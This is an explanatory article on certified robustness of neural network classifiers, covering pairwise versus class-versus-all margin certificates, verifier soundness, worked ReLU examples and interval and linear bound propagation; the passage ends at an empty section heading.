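# Certified robustness of neural networks: class-versus-all and pairwise margin verification

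## What does a robustness certificate promise?

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change to a particular input, within a stated limit, alters the class that a classifier predicts for it. Interest in such proofs grew out of the discovery in 2013 that neural networks can sort ordinary photographs very accurately yet misclassify copies with changes too slight for a person to notice. Testing can find these failures but cannot rule them out, because even a small picture has far more slightly altered copies than anyone could try. A certificate rules out all such failures within its limit for that one input.

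### Scores, perturbations and adversarial examples

A classifier assigns each input to one of K classes. For MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, K is ten. A neural network computes one number per class, called a score or logit, and predicts the class with the highest score. It computes the scores through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer, with weights learned in training, and passes it through a non-linear function. The most important such function here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU therefore has two states, which *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) calls active and inactive. If the state of every ReLU is fixed, the whole network becomes a linear function, which is easy to analyse, but n ReLUs can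 have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states.

The perturbation set is the set of changed inputs that a guarantee covers. It usually contains every input within distance ε of the original, measured by a chosen norm. The maximum norm (ℓ∞) is the largest change to any single pixel. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, all pixels may change at once, each by up to a tenth of the full range. The Euclidean norm (ℓ2) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a large change to a few pixels can have the same norm as a small change to many. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, notes that for an image of two pixels the three sets are a square, a disc and a diamond.

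None of these shapes matches what people find similar. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, calls the norm ball "a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity". The norm ball is useful because it defines exactly what the attacker can do. But a certificate for one norm and one ε guarantees nothing about inputs outside that ball. Rotating a picture slightly, for instance, can change many pixels by much more than 0.1.

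An adversarial example is an input inside the perturbation set that the network misclassifies. Finding one can take very little computation. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which computes how the network's training loss responds to each pixel and then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. One step with ε = 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record, changed GoogLeNet's classification of a photograph. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, the method raised the error rate of one kind of network from about 1% to 89.4%, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

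Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the effect to many small changes adding up. If a unit computes a weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of average magnitude m, then changing every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the sum increases it by εmn. This increase grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Random changes mostly cancel out in the sum, so a network can be robust to random noise and still fail against an attacker.

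### Why a failed attack proves nothing

An attack searches for an adversarial example, an altered input that the network misclassifies. Anyone can verify a successful attack by running the network on that input. A failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists, because the search may have missed one.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were claimed, without proof, to be robust against an attacker who knows the whole network. The study left out two defences from the same conference that did claim proofs. Seven of the nine depended on an effect that spoils the gradient, the signal that most attacks follow. Some contained a step with no usable derivative, some added randomness, and some ran a computation so long that the gradient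 vanished or blew up. Earlier attacks had failed because they lacked a useful gradient, even though adversarial examples still existed. Athalye and colleagues designed attacks that worked around this. Where a defence cleaned up the image with a non-differentiable filter, for example, they ran the filter as usual but computed the gradient as if it left the image unchanged. Their attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially. Athalye and colleagues note that one successful attack is enough to refute a defence, whereas "a defender must show no attack can succeed".

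A made-up example with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, shows how a proof can cover infinitely many inputs. Suppose the score of class A exceeds the score of class B by 3x₁ − x₂. At x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, the lead is 1. If each pixel can move by at most ε, the lead falls most when x₁ decreases by ε and x₂ increases by ε, for a loss of 3ε + ε = 4ε. At ε = 0.2, the lead is still at least 0.2, which proves that A wins on the entire square of allowed inputs without searching it. At ε = 0.25, the lead can fall to zero. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) starts from this calculation, which is exact for linear classifiers. In a ReLU network, the effective weights vary with the input, so a proof has to bound the loss of lead over the whole set of allowed inputs.

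Attacks and certificates both bound the size of the smallest input change that flips the classifier's decision. A successful attack gives an upper bound, and a certificate gives a lower bound (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017, *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*).

### Margins and radii

The "lead" in the example has a standard name. Write $s_k(x)$ for the score of class k at input x, and let c be the class under certification, normally the predicted one. The pairwise margin against a rival class j is

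$$m_j(x) = s_c(x) - s_j(x).$$

Suppose a network scores an image at 7.1 for "3", 6.4 for "8", 2.0 for "5", and lower still for the other digits. The margin of "3" over "5" is 5.1, and its margin over "8" is 0.7, the smallest of the nine. The network predicts "3" exactly when all nine margins are positive.

A pairwise certificate proves that one of these margins stays positive on the whole perturbation set. It might prove that no permitted change lifts "8" above "3", without settling whether one could lift "5" above "3". A class-versus-all certificate proves this for every rival, and is what people usually mean when they call a prediction certified. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) does this one rival at a time by computing a lower bound on each margin. If all the bounds are positive, no permitted change can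 produce another class.

The margin at the original image doesn't show how robust a network is unless we also know how fast that margin can shrink as the image changes. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) warn in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on one family of certificates, that an ordinary network may have a much larger margin than a specially built one and still lose it within a far shorter distance.

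Many methods report a certified radius instead of a yes or no for a fixed ε. The prediction provably does not change within this radius. The radius is a lower bound, often a loose one, on the distance to the nearest change of class, so a certified radius of 0.1 is not evidence that the prediction changes at 0.11.

### Robust, counterexample, unknown

A verifier is a program that tries to produce such proofs. It takes a network, an input and an ε, and returns "robust", a counterexample, or "unknown".

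A verifier is sound if it never returns "robust" when the network assigns another class to some input in the perturbation set. A certificate requires soundness. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it finds a proof or a counterexample in every case. Katz and colleagues' Reluplex is complete. Complete verification can take a long time because the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so with a time limit even a complete verifier will sometimes return "unknown". An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" however long it runs. It typically computes a conservative lower bound on each margin. If the bound is negative, the true margin may also be negative, or the bound may be too loose.

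Raghunathan and colleagues show how little we can conclude from an "unknown" result. They trained a small network on MNIST, and an attack that changed each pixel by up to ε = 0.1 caused errors on 15% of the test images. Their own verifier proved that no attack within that limit could cause errors on more than 35%. Wong and Kolter's method, on the same network, could prove only that the error stays below 99%. Both bounds are sound, and the true worst-case error lies between 15% and 35%. On a second network of the same design, trained to suit Wong and Kolter's method, that method proved a limit of 26%, while Raghunathan and colleagues' verifier proved only 93%. How much a sound verifier can prove therefore depends heavily on whether the network was trained to suit it.

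Some verifiers also use random sampling, and Li and colleagues call these probabilistic. A deterministic verifier always withholds the certificate from a non-robust input, but a probabilistic verifier does so with a probability fixed in advance, such as 99.9%.

### Stable does not mean correct

A certificate guarantees that a network's prediction stays the same throughout the perturbation set, whether or not that prediction is correct. If a network classifies a "7" as a "1", and a verifier proves that all nine margins of "1" stay positive over that set, the certificate is valid. Brau and colleagues describe such a model as one that "remains confidently wrong throughout a neighborhood". In the extreme case, a classifier that returns "1" for every image is useless, but each of its predictions has a certificate of unlimited radius.

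Test sets include the true labels, so a researcher can certify the margins of the true class, which shows that the prediction is right and stays right. New inputs have no labels. Wong and Kolter describe both situations, and for new inputs they propose flagging every prediction that their method cannot certify. This catches every adversarial example within the chosen limit, along with some harmless images, but an image that isn't flagged may still be misclassified. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, which counts only predictions that are both correct and certified.

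A network's wrong answers can also be unstable. Raghunathan and colleagues report other researchers' exact analysis of a 72-unit network on ten images of digits. The network misread four of the images before any change, and changes of less than 0.07 per pixel were enough to switch its answer on three of those four to a different wrong digit.

Stability can be a fault if ε is too large. Hein and Andriushchenko trained some classifiers so robust that the change needed to flip the decision also turned the image into what a person would call another digit. A certificate that reached beyond that point would guarantee that the classifier kept the original label when it was no longer correct.

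Robustness also differs from provability. A network may resist every possible attack at some ε and still have a structure that prevents any practical verifier from proving it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, but its radii may be tiny.

### From the first attacks to the first proofs

In 2013, Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade both neural networks and support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, by altering the input at test time. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They also calculated, layer by layer, a limit on how much a network can amplify a change to its input. These limits were too large to rule out adversarial examples, but the idea of proving robustness was already there.

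For some years, most researchers worked on defences without proofs. The best known is adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. In an MNIST experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, it cut the error under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, but it gave no guarantee against a better attack. Methods for proving robustness in networks of useful size appeared in 2017 and 2018, and they fall into three families.

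Deterministic verification analyses a given network over the whole perturbation set, either exactly or with a relaxation, a simpler problem that includes everything the real network can do. In early 2017, Katz and colleagues used exact analysis to prove properties, including some robustness properties, of 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, about ten times the size that earlier tools could handle. Wong and Kolter, and at about the same time Raghunathan and colleagues, used relaxations and also trained networks so that the proofs would succeed. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, Wong and Kolter's network provably has less than 5.8% error under any attack, against 35% for Raghunathan and colleagues. Most of that gap is probably due to the networks, since Wong and Kolter's method extends to deeper, convolutional ones. On the small design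 that both groups tried, the figures were 26% and 35%.

Lipschitz certificates use a bound on how fast the scores can change as the input moves. Dividing a margin by the fastest rate at which it can shrink gives a certified radius. Hein and Andriushchenko published the first such guarantee for individual inputs in May 2017. They bounded the rate only near the given input, and in their experiments these local bounds were up to eight times smaller than the network-wide bounds Szegedy and colleagues had suggested.

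Randomized smoothing replaces the classifier with a vote over many noisy copies of the input, and derives a radius from how lopsided the vote is. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018) introduced a forerunner, PixelDP, which adds noise inside the network and averages the scores over repeated runs. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) is the standard reference for the voting version. The method works with any underlying network, however large, but the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network. The program estimates the vote from a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of error, which more samples can reduce.

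## Is certifying every pairwise margin the same as certifying a class against all others?

Certifying every pairwise margin is the same as certifying a class against all others, provided that all the pairwise proofs cover the same network and the same perturbation set. With K classes, the K − 1 pairwise certificates, one per rival, together form one class-versus-all certificate. This equivalence holds for the true margins, but not for a method that bounds each score separately, compares one class's score with a fixed threshold, or leaves some rivals out.

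### Why the order of the minima does not matter

Let S be the perturbation set and c the class under certification. A class-versus-all certificate and a full set of pairwise certificates cover exactly the same combinations of an input in S and a rival, so they prove the same thing. The worst-case margins agree too:

$$\min_{x \in S}\ \min_{j \neq c}\ m_j(x) \;=\; \min_{j \neq c}\ \min_{x \in S}\ m_j(x).$$

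To prove this, let L be the left side and R the right side, and take any input x and any rival j. The margin $m_j(x)$ is at least the smallest value of $m_j$ on S, which is at least R. This holds for every x and j, so L ≥ R. The same margin is at least the smallest margin at x, which is at least L, so R ≥ L. The proof assumes only that the minima exist, so it doesn't depend on ReLUs or norms. The minima exist when the scores are continuous and S is closed and bounded, as the usual norm balls are.

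The two minima appear in both orders in the literature. The outer minimum is over inputs in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) and over rivals in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026).

Certifying class c against all others therefore requires a proof for every rival. The verifier can stop as soon as it finds one input at which any rival beats c, because that input refutes the class-versus-all claim. Eight proofs and one "unknown" on an MNIST image leave the claim undecided. If the proofs cover balls of different radii, together they certify c only on the smallest ball.

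Certifying a class against all others requires certifying every pairwise margin, and a verifier can save work by handling these margins separately. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) describes a procedure, CORE, that takes the rival classes one at a time. It tries several verifiers in sequence on each rival and moves to the next rival as soon as one verifier succeeds. On an MNIST benchmark, variants of CORE matched the certified accuracy of an existing verifier and cut the average time by up to 86%.

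The alternative is to handle all rivals in one optimization problem. Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, add a switch $\beta_j$ for each rival, equal to 0 or 1, and require exactly one switch to be on. They then minimise

$$s_c(x) - \sum_{j \neq c} \beta_j\, s_j(x)$$

over the input and the switches together, so that the solution picks out the worst rival along with the worst input. They prove that the exact minimum equals the least of the K − 1 pairwise minima.

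Nobody can solve the exact problem for networks of useful size, so Boyer and colleagues relax it, and the relaxed single and pairwise problems are no longer equivalent. On the smaller of two MNIST networks, the single problem certified 25 of 96 correctly classified images and the pairwise problems certified 41. On the larger network, the single problem certified 71 of 100 and the pairwise problems certified 56. Fractional switches alone could not cause a gap, because a weighted average of margins is never below the smallest of them. The looseness must come from something else, such as the way the relaxation treats products of switches and network values. However, the single problem also included far more of the optional constraints that tighten a relaxation, and it left out some neurons, which loosens it. The results therefore show that the choice of formulation can matter in practice, but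 not which formulation is tighter.

The single problem's speed advantage is clearer when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, solving the single problem took about 2,100 seconds per image and certified 121 of 139 images. The pairwise version with the same kind of extra constraints took about 92,800 seconds on the one image Boyer and colleagues tried. They also note that having more classes itself makes certification harder, because the result is a minimum over more margins.

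### Ties

A tie, where the smallest margin is exactly zero, passes for Boyer and colleagues because they accept a margin of zero or more. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* rejects ties because it requires a minimum above zero.

The difference rarely affects a practical result, but accepting ties can produce a meaningless certificate. If a network gives every class the same score at every input, all its margins are zero. Under the "zero or more" rule, any class would be certified as robust, and the prediction would depend on how the software breaks ties. If it picks the first class in the list, reordering the list changes the prediction. Requiring strictly positive margins guarantees a single highest-scoring class.

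It also matters whether the perturbation set is open or closed. If a rival class first ties class c at exactly distance ε, class c still wins at every smaller distance, but the margin has no positive lower bound over those points. Including the boundary in the set and requiring a positive minimum margin removes the ambiguity.

### A network with four classes

A small example makes the differences concrete. The input is a single number x, the original input is 0, and the perturbation set is the interval from −1 to 1. The network has three ReLUs,

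$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 0.5),$$

and four classes with the scores

$$A = 2 + h_1, \qquad B = 1.5 + h_1, \qquad C = 0.5 + 2h_1 + h_2, \qquad D = 1.9 + 2h_1 - h_3.$$

Each score is piecewise linear in x, as is the difference of any two scores, and their slopes can change only at x = −0.5 and x = 0, where a ReLU changes state. Their maximum and minimum values on the interval can therefore be found by evaluating them at these two points and at the two ends of the interval.

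| x | A | B | C | D | A − B | A − C | A − D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| −0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

A's exact smallest margins are 0.5 over B, 0.5 over C and 0.1 over D. All three are positive, so A is robust on the whole interval, and its worst-case margin against all rivals is 0.1. A large network has too many bends to list, so verifiers compute lower bounds on the margins instead.

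### Separate score ranges

The shortcut of comparing score ranges does not certify A in the example, even when the ranges are exact. The lowest value of A would have to exceed the highest value of every rival, but A can fall to 2, while B and C can reach 2.5 and D can reach 2.4.

The shortcut fails because it combines scores from different inputs. A equals 2 only when x is zero or negative. The rivals reach their highest scores only at x = 1, where A has risen to 3. In general,

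$$\min_{x \in S} s_c(x) - \max_{x \in S} s_j(x) \;\le\; \min_{x \in S}\bigl(s_c(x) - s_j(x)\bigr).$$

The left side is computed as if an attacker could use one input to lower c and another to raise j, but a real attacker has to use a single input for both. For A and B, the left side is −0.5 and the right side is 0.5. The shortcut is still sound, because a positive left side proves the pair safe, but it fails to certify many safe pairs.

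Much of the loss comes from changes that the scores share. In the example, subtracting h₁ from all four scores changes no margin and no prediction. A's score is then always 2, while the highest scores of B, C and D are 1.5, 1.5 and 1.9, so comparing the separate ranges now proves that A is robust. Two networks can therefore make identical decisions on every input and still get opposite results from this test.

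Verifiers usually avoid the problem by forming the margins before they compute any bounds. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh, 2019) does this by subtracting each rival class's last-layer weights and constant terms from those of the true class. The resulting network's K − 1 outputs are the margins. In the example, A − B becomes the constant 0.5, because the h₁ terms cancel, and A − C becomes 1.5 − h₁ − h₂.

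### Fixed thresholds and one-versus-all scores

Another shortcut compares scores with a fixed threshold. In the example, a verifier could prove that A always stays above 1.9, but this doesn't certify the prediction unless the rivals also stay below 1.9, and all of them can reach at least 2.4. No other threshold works either, because a threshold can separate A from its rivals on the whole interval only if A's range of scores doesn't overlap any of theirs. This test therefore has the same weakness as the previous one.

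When the classes' values are non-negative and sum to one, as vote shares do, a class with more than half must win, because no other class can also have more than half. But a class can win with less than half. Softmax, the standard way to turn scores into probabilities, gives A only about 42% at x = 0, although A scores higher than every other class there and on the rest of the interval.

Thresholds cause more serious trouble with one-versus-all training, which splits a problem with K classes into K yes-or-no questions. Each class gets its own score, and a positive score means the input is classified as belonging to that class. For a single yes-or-no question, the decision changes where the score crosses zero, so a proof that the score stays positive certifies the answer. With several classes, the usual rule is to predict the class with the highest score, so a class can lose with a positive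 score or win when all the scores are negative.

In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) discuss this question for networks whose scores change by no more than the distance the input moves. Suppose A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.8. A's score stays positive for any move shorter than 0.9, but the prediction is guaranteed only for moves shorter than 0.05, because A could fall and B rise at the greatest permitted rate until they meet. Béthune and colleagues conclude that the one-versus-all approach "fails to yield meaningful certificates" here. They replace the single score with the true class's score minus the best rival's score, which is the predicted class's smallest pairwise margin when the prediction is correct. In their experiments, training on this difference gave better robust accuracy than one-versus-all training and took less time.

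The problem is the threshold, because one-versus-all scores can support a good certificate if the proof compares them with each other. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) does this for an attacker who changes labels in the training data instead of the input. It trains one binary classifier per class and predicts the class with the highest score. For each rival class, it looks for the smallest number of label changes that would let that rival win, then takes the minimum over all rivals.

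The problem with separate score ranges also arises in robust training. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, note that ordinary one-versus-all training splits into K independent problems, but robust training does not, because the same perturbation enters all K losses. Solving the problems independently allows a different worst-case perturbation for each class, which can overstate the worst-case total loss but never understate it. They report that independent training still works quite well for boosted trees.

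### "Cannot become class C"

A single pairwise certificate can be useful when one particular confusion matters more than others, but it doesn't rule out a change to any other class. If the interval in the example is widened to run from −2 to 2, the scores of B and D still stay below A's, so two of the three pairwise certificates hold. But C's score exceeds A's beyond a distance of 1.5, so an attacker can still change the prediction even though the certificates for B and D are correct.

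"The prediction cannot become C" can also be a weaker claim than a pairwise certificate. Suppose that after some permitted change, an image of a "3" scores 4 for "3", 5 for "8" and 6 for "9". The margin of "3" over "8" is negative, so that pair cannot be certified. But the network predicts "9" here, and perhaps no permitted change makes it predict "8". A certified positive margin over "8" proves that the network never predicts "8", but the converse doesn't hold. This difference doesn't affect class-versus-all certification, because the network doesn't predict "3" on any input where "8" scores higher than "3".

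Averaging partial results can also make a network look better than it is. Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh define "verified error" as the share of images that lack a proof against at least one rival, and "targeted verified error" as the share of image-rival pairs that lack a proof. If every image in a ten-class test set has proofs against all but one of its nine rivals, the targeted verified error is one in nine, or about 11%, while the verified error is 100%. Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh call the targeted version weaker and use it mainly because it is easier to optimise during training.

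### The runner-up is not always the nearest rival

Certifying the predicted class against only the runner-up, the class with the second-highest score at the original input, is not enough. In the example, the runner-up is B, with a margin of 0.5. A − B is 0.5 everywhere, so B never overtakes A. C starts with the lowest score, 1.5 below A, but is the first to reach A's score as the input changes.

| Rival | Margin at x = 0 | Smallest margin on [−1, 1] | Distance at which it draws level with A |
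|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | never |
| C | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.1 | never |

Each column has a different closest rival. B is closest in score at the start, D comes closest in score within the interval, and C is closest in distance. So a small worst-case margin on one perturbation set does not indicate that the rival would outscore the certified class somewhere in a slightly larger set.

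*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) shows that, for a linear classifier with a limit of ε per pixel, the earlier two-pixel calculation applies to each rival separately. A rival's distance is its margin divided by its sensitivity, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the two classes' effective weights. A rival with a margin of 2 and a sensitivity of 10 is at distance 0.2, so it is nearer than a rival with a margin of 1 and a sensitivity of 2, which is at distance 0.5.

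The ratio can mislead in a ReLU network, where the sensitivity varies with the input. In the example, A − D is 0.6 at x = 0 and falls by one unit per unit of distance as x moves left. It stops falling at x = −0.5, where the ReLU h₃ switches off, and stays at 0.1 from there on. Extrapolating from the slope at x = 0 would wrongly predict that D ties with A at distance 0.6, well before C.

The exact class-versus-all distance is the smallest of the distances to a tie with each rival. A tie between the predicted class c and a rival j does not mark a change of prediction from c to j if a third class is ahead of both. Alexandr and colleagues prove that this cannot happen at the nearest tie. If a third class k led there, c and k would have to be level somewhere on the straight line from the original input, where c is ahead of k, to that point. That tie would be nearer than the one assumed to be nearest.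 The proof requires continuous scores and a unique winner at the original input.

This simplifies the computation. For each rival, Alexandr and colleagues only have to find the nearest point where two scores are equal, without checking that all the other classes are lower. For an input of n numbers, that means solving n + 1 equations instead of n + K − 1. Their method gives exact distances, but it applies to networks built from polynomials and requires a lot of computation as the networks grow.

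### One search per example in robust boosting

The choice between pairwise and one-versus-all conditions also arises in training. Boosting combines many modestly accurate ("weak") classifiers into a weighted vote. Abernethy, Awasthi and Kale (2021) asked in *A Multiclass Boosting Framework for Achieving Fast and Provable Adversarial Robustness* how good the weak classifiers must be for the vote to be robust.

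Abernethy and colleagues' pairwise condition assigns a loss to each combination of a training example and a wrong class j. The loss is −1 if the weak classifier is correct on the example's entire perturbation set, +1 if some permitted change makes it answer j, and 0 if permitted changes can produce errors but never the answer j. The condition holds if, for some fixed γ > 0, the training procedure can find a weak classifier whose weighted average loss is at most −γ, however the combinations are weighted. They prove that some weighted vote of weak classifiers is then correct on the entire perturbation set of every training example.

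The proof uses the minimax theorem from game theory. If a good weak classifier exists for every weighting, then one fixed mixture of weak classifiers is good for all the combinations at once. In that mixture, the classifiers that are always right on an example have more total weight than those that some change to the input can make predict j. At any one altered input, the right class gets at least the votes of the first group and j gets at most the votes of the second, so the right class beats j. Since this holds for each j, the mixture predicts the right class.

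Evaluating the pairwise loss can require K − 1 searches per example, each for a perturbation that produces a different wrong class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so it can require 999 searches. Abernethy and colleagues therefore propose a one-versus-all condition with a simpler loss, which is −1 if the weak classifier is right on the whole perturbation set and +1 otherwise. Evaluating this loss takes one search per example, for a perturbation that causes any error.

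The one-versus-all condition is sufficient because its loss is never lower than the pairwise loss, but it is stricter. Suppose there are ten classes and all combinations have equal weight. A weak classifier is robustly right on 20% of the examples, and on each of the others, permitted changes can make it predict exactly one wrong class. Its average pairwise loss is −0.2 + 0.8/9, or about −0.11, which meets the pairwise condition for a small γ. Its one-versus-all loss is −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6, which is too high. To meet the one-versus-all condition, a weak classifier must be robustly right on at least (1 + γ)/2 of the examples by weight, which is more than half.

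The stricter condition also guarantees that the right class receives at least (1 + γ)/2 of the vote at every permitted input. This is an outright majority, which is a stronger result than receiving more than any one rival. The threshold of one half is valid here because the vote shares sum to one.

These theorems concern training examples and assume that the search for errors never misses one. In their experiments, Abernethy and colleagues searched with a gradient-based attack, so the resulting accuracies against pixel changes are measured, not certified. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a vote of five networks reached 47.4% accuracy under attack at ε = 8/255, compared with 46% for a single larger network that took longer to train.

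Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) later proved in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* that even the pairwise condition is stricter than necessary. That condition credits a weak classifier only when it is right on an example's whole perturbation set. The paper's condition puts weights on particular perturbations as well as on examples and wrong classes, so a weak classifier only has to give the right answer more often than the wrong one, by a fixed amount, at those perturbed inputs. They also proved that no boosting method can guarantee a perfectly robust vote on the training set under a milder condition.

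Their work also weakens the practical case for one-versus-all training. For each example, their algorithm searches for one perturbation that raises the sum of the pairwise losses over all wrong classes. When they used this search to train a single network, it added less than 5% to the running time, so an attack can account for every wrong class without K − 1 separate searches. After five rounds of boosting, their ensemble had 54.4% accuracy under attack and 86.2% on unaltered images, compared with 53.3% and 82.8% for their best version of Abernethy and colleagues' algorithm.

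## How do verifiers put a lower bound on a margin?

Verifiers put a lower bound on a margin by computing, layer by layer, the range of values each unit of the network can take over the perturbation set. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a lowest and a highest value for each unit. Linear bound propagation, best known from CROWN, encloses each unit between two straight lines, which takes more computation but usually gives tighter bounds. Both methods give tighter bounds if the verifier makes the margin an output of the network before computing any bounds.

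### Interval bound propagation

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each unit's range by its midpoint μ and its half-width r. A linear layer with weights W and constant terms b turns the midpoints and half-widths of one layer into those of the next:

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

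where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The new range runs from μ′ − r′ to μ′ + r′. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the verifier simply applies it to both ends of the range. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

In the four-class example, x runs from −1 to 1, so the units h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1. The input of h₃ runs from −0.5 to 1.5, so h₃ lies between 0 and 1.5. Each range is exact, but together they allow combinations that never occur. For instance, h₁ reaches 1 only at x = 1 and h₂ only at x = −1, yet the ranges allow both to equal 1 at once.

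Interval bounds put A's score between 2 and 3, B's between 1.5 and 2.5, C's between 0.5 and 3.5, and D's between 0.4 and 3.9. The upper bounds for C and D are loose, since C's score never actually exceeds 2.5 and D's never exceeds 2.4. Subtracting each rival's upper bound from A's lower bound gives margin bounds of −0.5 for B, −1.5 for C and −1.9 for D. All three are negative, so this calculation certifies nothing.

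### Making the margin an output

The remedy is to form the margins first, which is easy because the last layer is linear. If h is the list of values in the last hidden layer, the scores are Wh + b. The margin of class c over class j is the result of multiplying the scores by a row that has 1 in position c, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, write this row as the difference of two unit vectors. Stacking the K − 1 rows, one per rival, gives a specification matrix M, and the margins are

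$$M(Wh + b) = (MW)h + Mb.$$

The verifier computes MW and Mb and uses them in place of the last layer. For class A in the example,

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0&0\\1&0&-1&0\\1&0&0&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad MW=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\-1&-1&0\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad Mb=\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\1.5\\0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The last row, for instance, means that A − D is 0.1 − h₁ + h₃. With the same hidden ranges as before, the lowest possible values are 0.5 for A − B, 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 for A − C, and 0.1 − 1 + 0 = −0.9 for A − D. The pair A and B now has a certificate, and the other two bounds have each risen by 1.

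Merging never makes an interval bound worse. With or without it, the bound is the same midpoint for the margin minus an allowance for the hidden units' half-widths $r_i$. With separate score bounds, the allowance is the sum of $(|w_{ci}| + |w_{ji}|)\,r_i$ over the hidden units, where $w_{ci}$ and $w_{ji}$ are the two classes' weights on unit i. With merging, it is the sum of $|w_{ci} - w_{ji}|\,r_i$, which is never larger. The two allowances differ when a unit raises both scores or lowers both. In the example, h₁ raises all four scores. Its half-width is 0.5, and its weight is 1 in A and at least 1 in every rival, so merging saves 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1 for each pair.

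How much merging helps depends on the network. Gowal and colleagues trained networks on MNIST at ε = 0.4 with and without merging, and evaluated all of them with merged bounds. For a small network, merging during training reduced the median verified error over ten runs from 30.09% to 26.21%. For a large one, it reduced the error only from 18.32% to 18.03%. They attribute the smaller gain to the large network's greater capacity, which lets it adapt during training until even the looser bound is fairly tight. A network trained without the bounds has had no chance to adapt in this way.

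Merging requires the property to be a linear function of the scores. It isn't linear in the networks that Baharlouei and colleagues study, which have extra "abstain" classes for suspicious inputs. A rival class is harmless if either the true class or an abstain class outscores it, so the property depends on the largest of several margins. Adding a layer that takes the maximum over the abstain classes would leave the network's decisions unchanged, but interval bounds get looser with every layer. On 400 points in a toy problem, interval propagation failed to verify 13 points for a network with two abstain classes, and 21 for an equivalent network with one more layer and a single abstain class.

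### Two lines for each ReLU

Interval bounds are loose mainly because they discard the dependence of each unit on the input. Linear bound propagation retains some of it. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0 the ReLU passes z on unchanged, and if u ≤ 0 it always returns zero, so neither case needs an approximation. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is called unstable, and the verifier encloses it between two lines:

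$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope α from 0 to 1. Every such line is a sound lower bound because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. A linear programming (LP) verifier, which uses a general-purpose solver on the relaxed problem, imposes the lower lines of slope 0 and slope 1 together. These two lines and the upper line form a triangle around the ReLU's graph.

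The lines depend on l and u, so the verifier must first compute a range for the input of every unstable unit. It can use interval propagation, or it can apply the linear method to each hidden unit as if that unit were the output. The second way is slower but gives narrower ranges, which make the lines tighter.

### Substituting backwards

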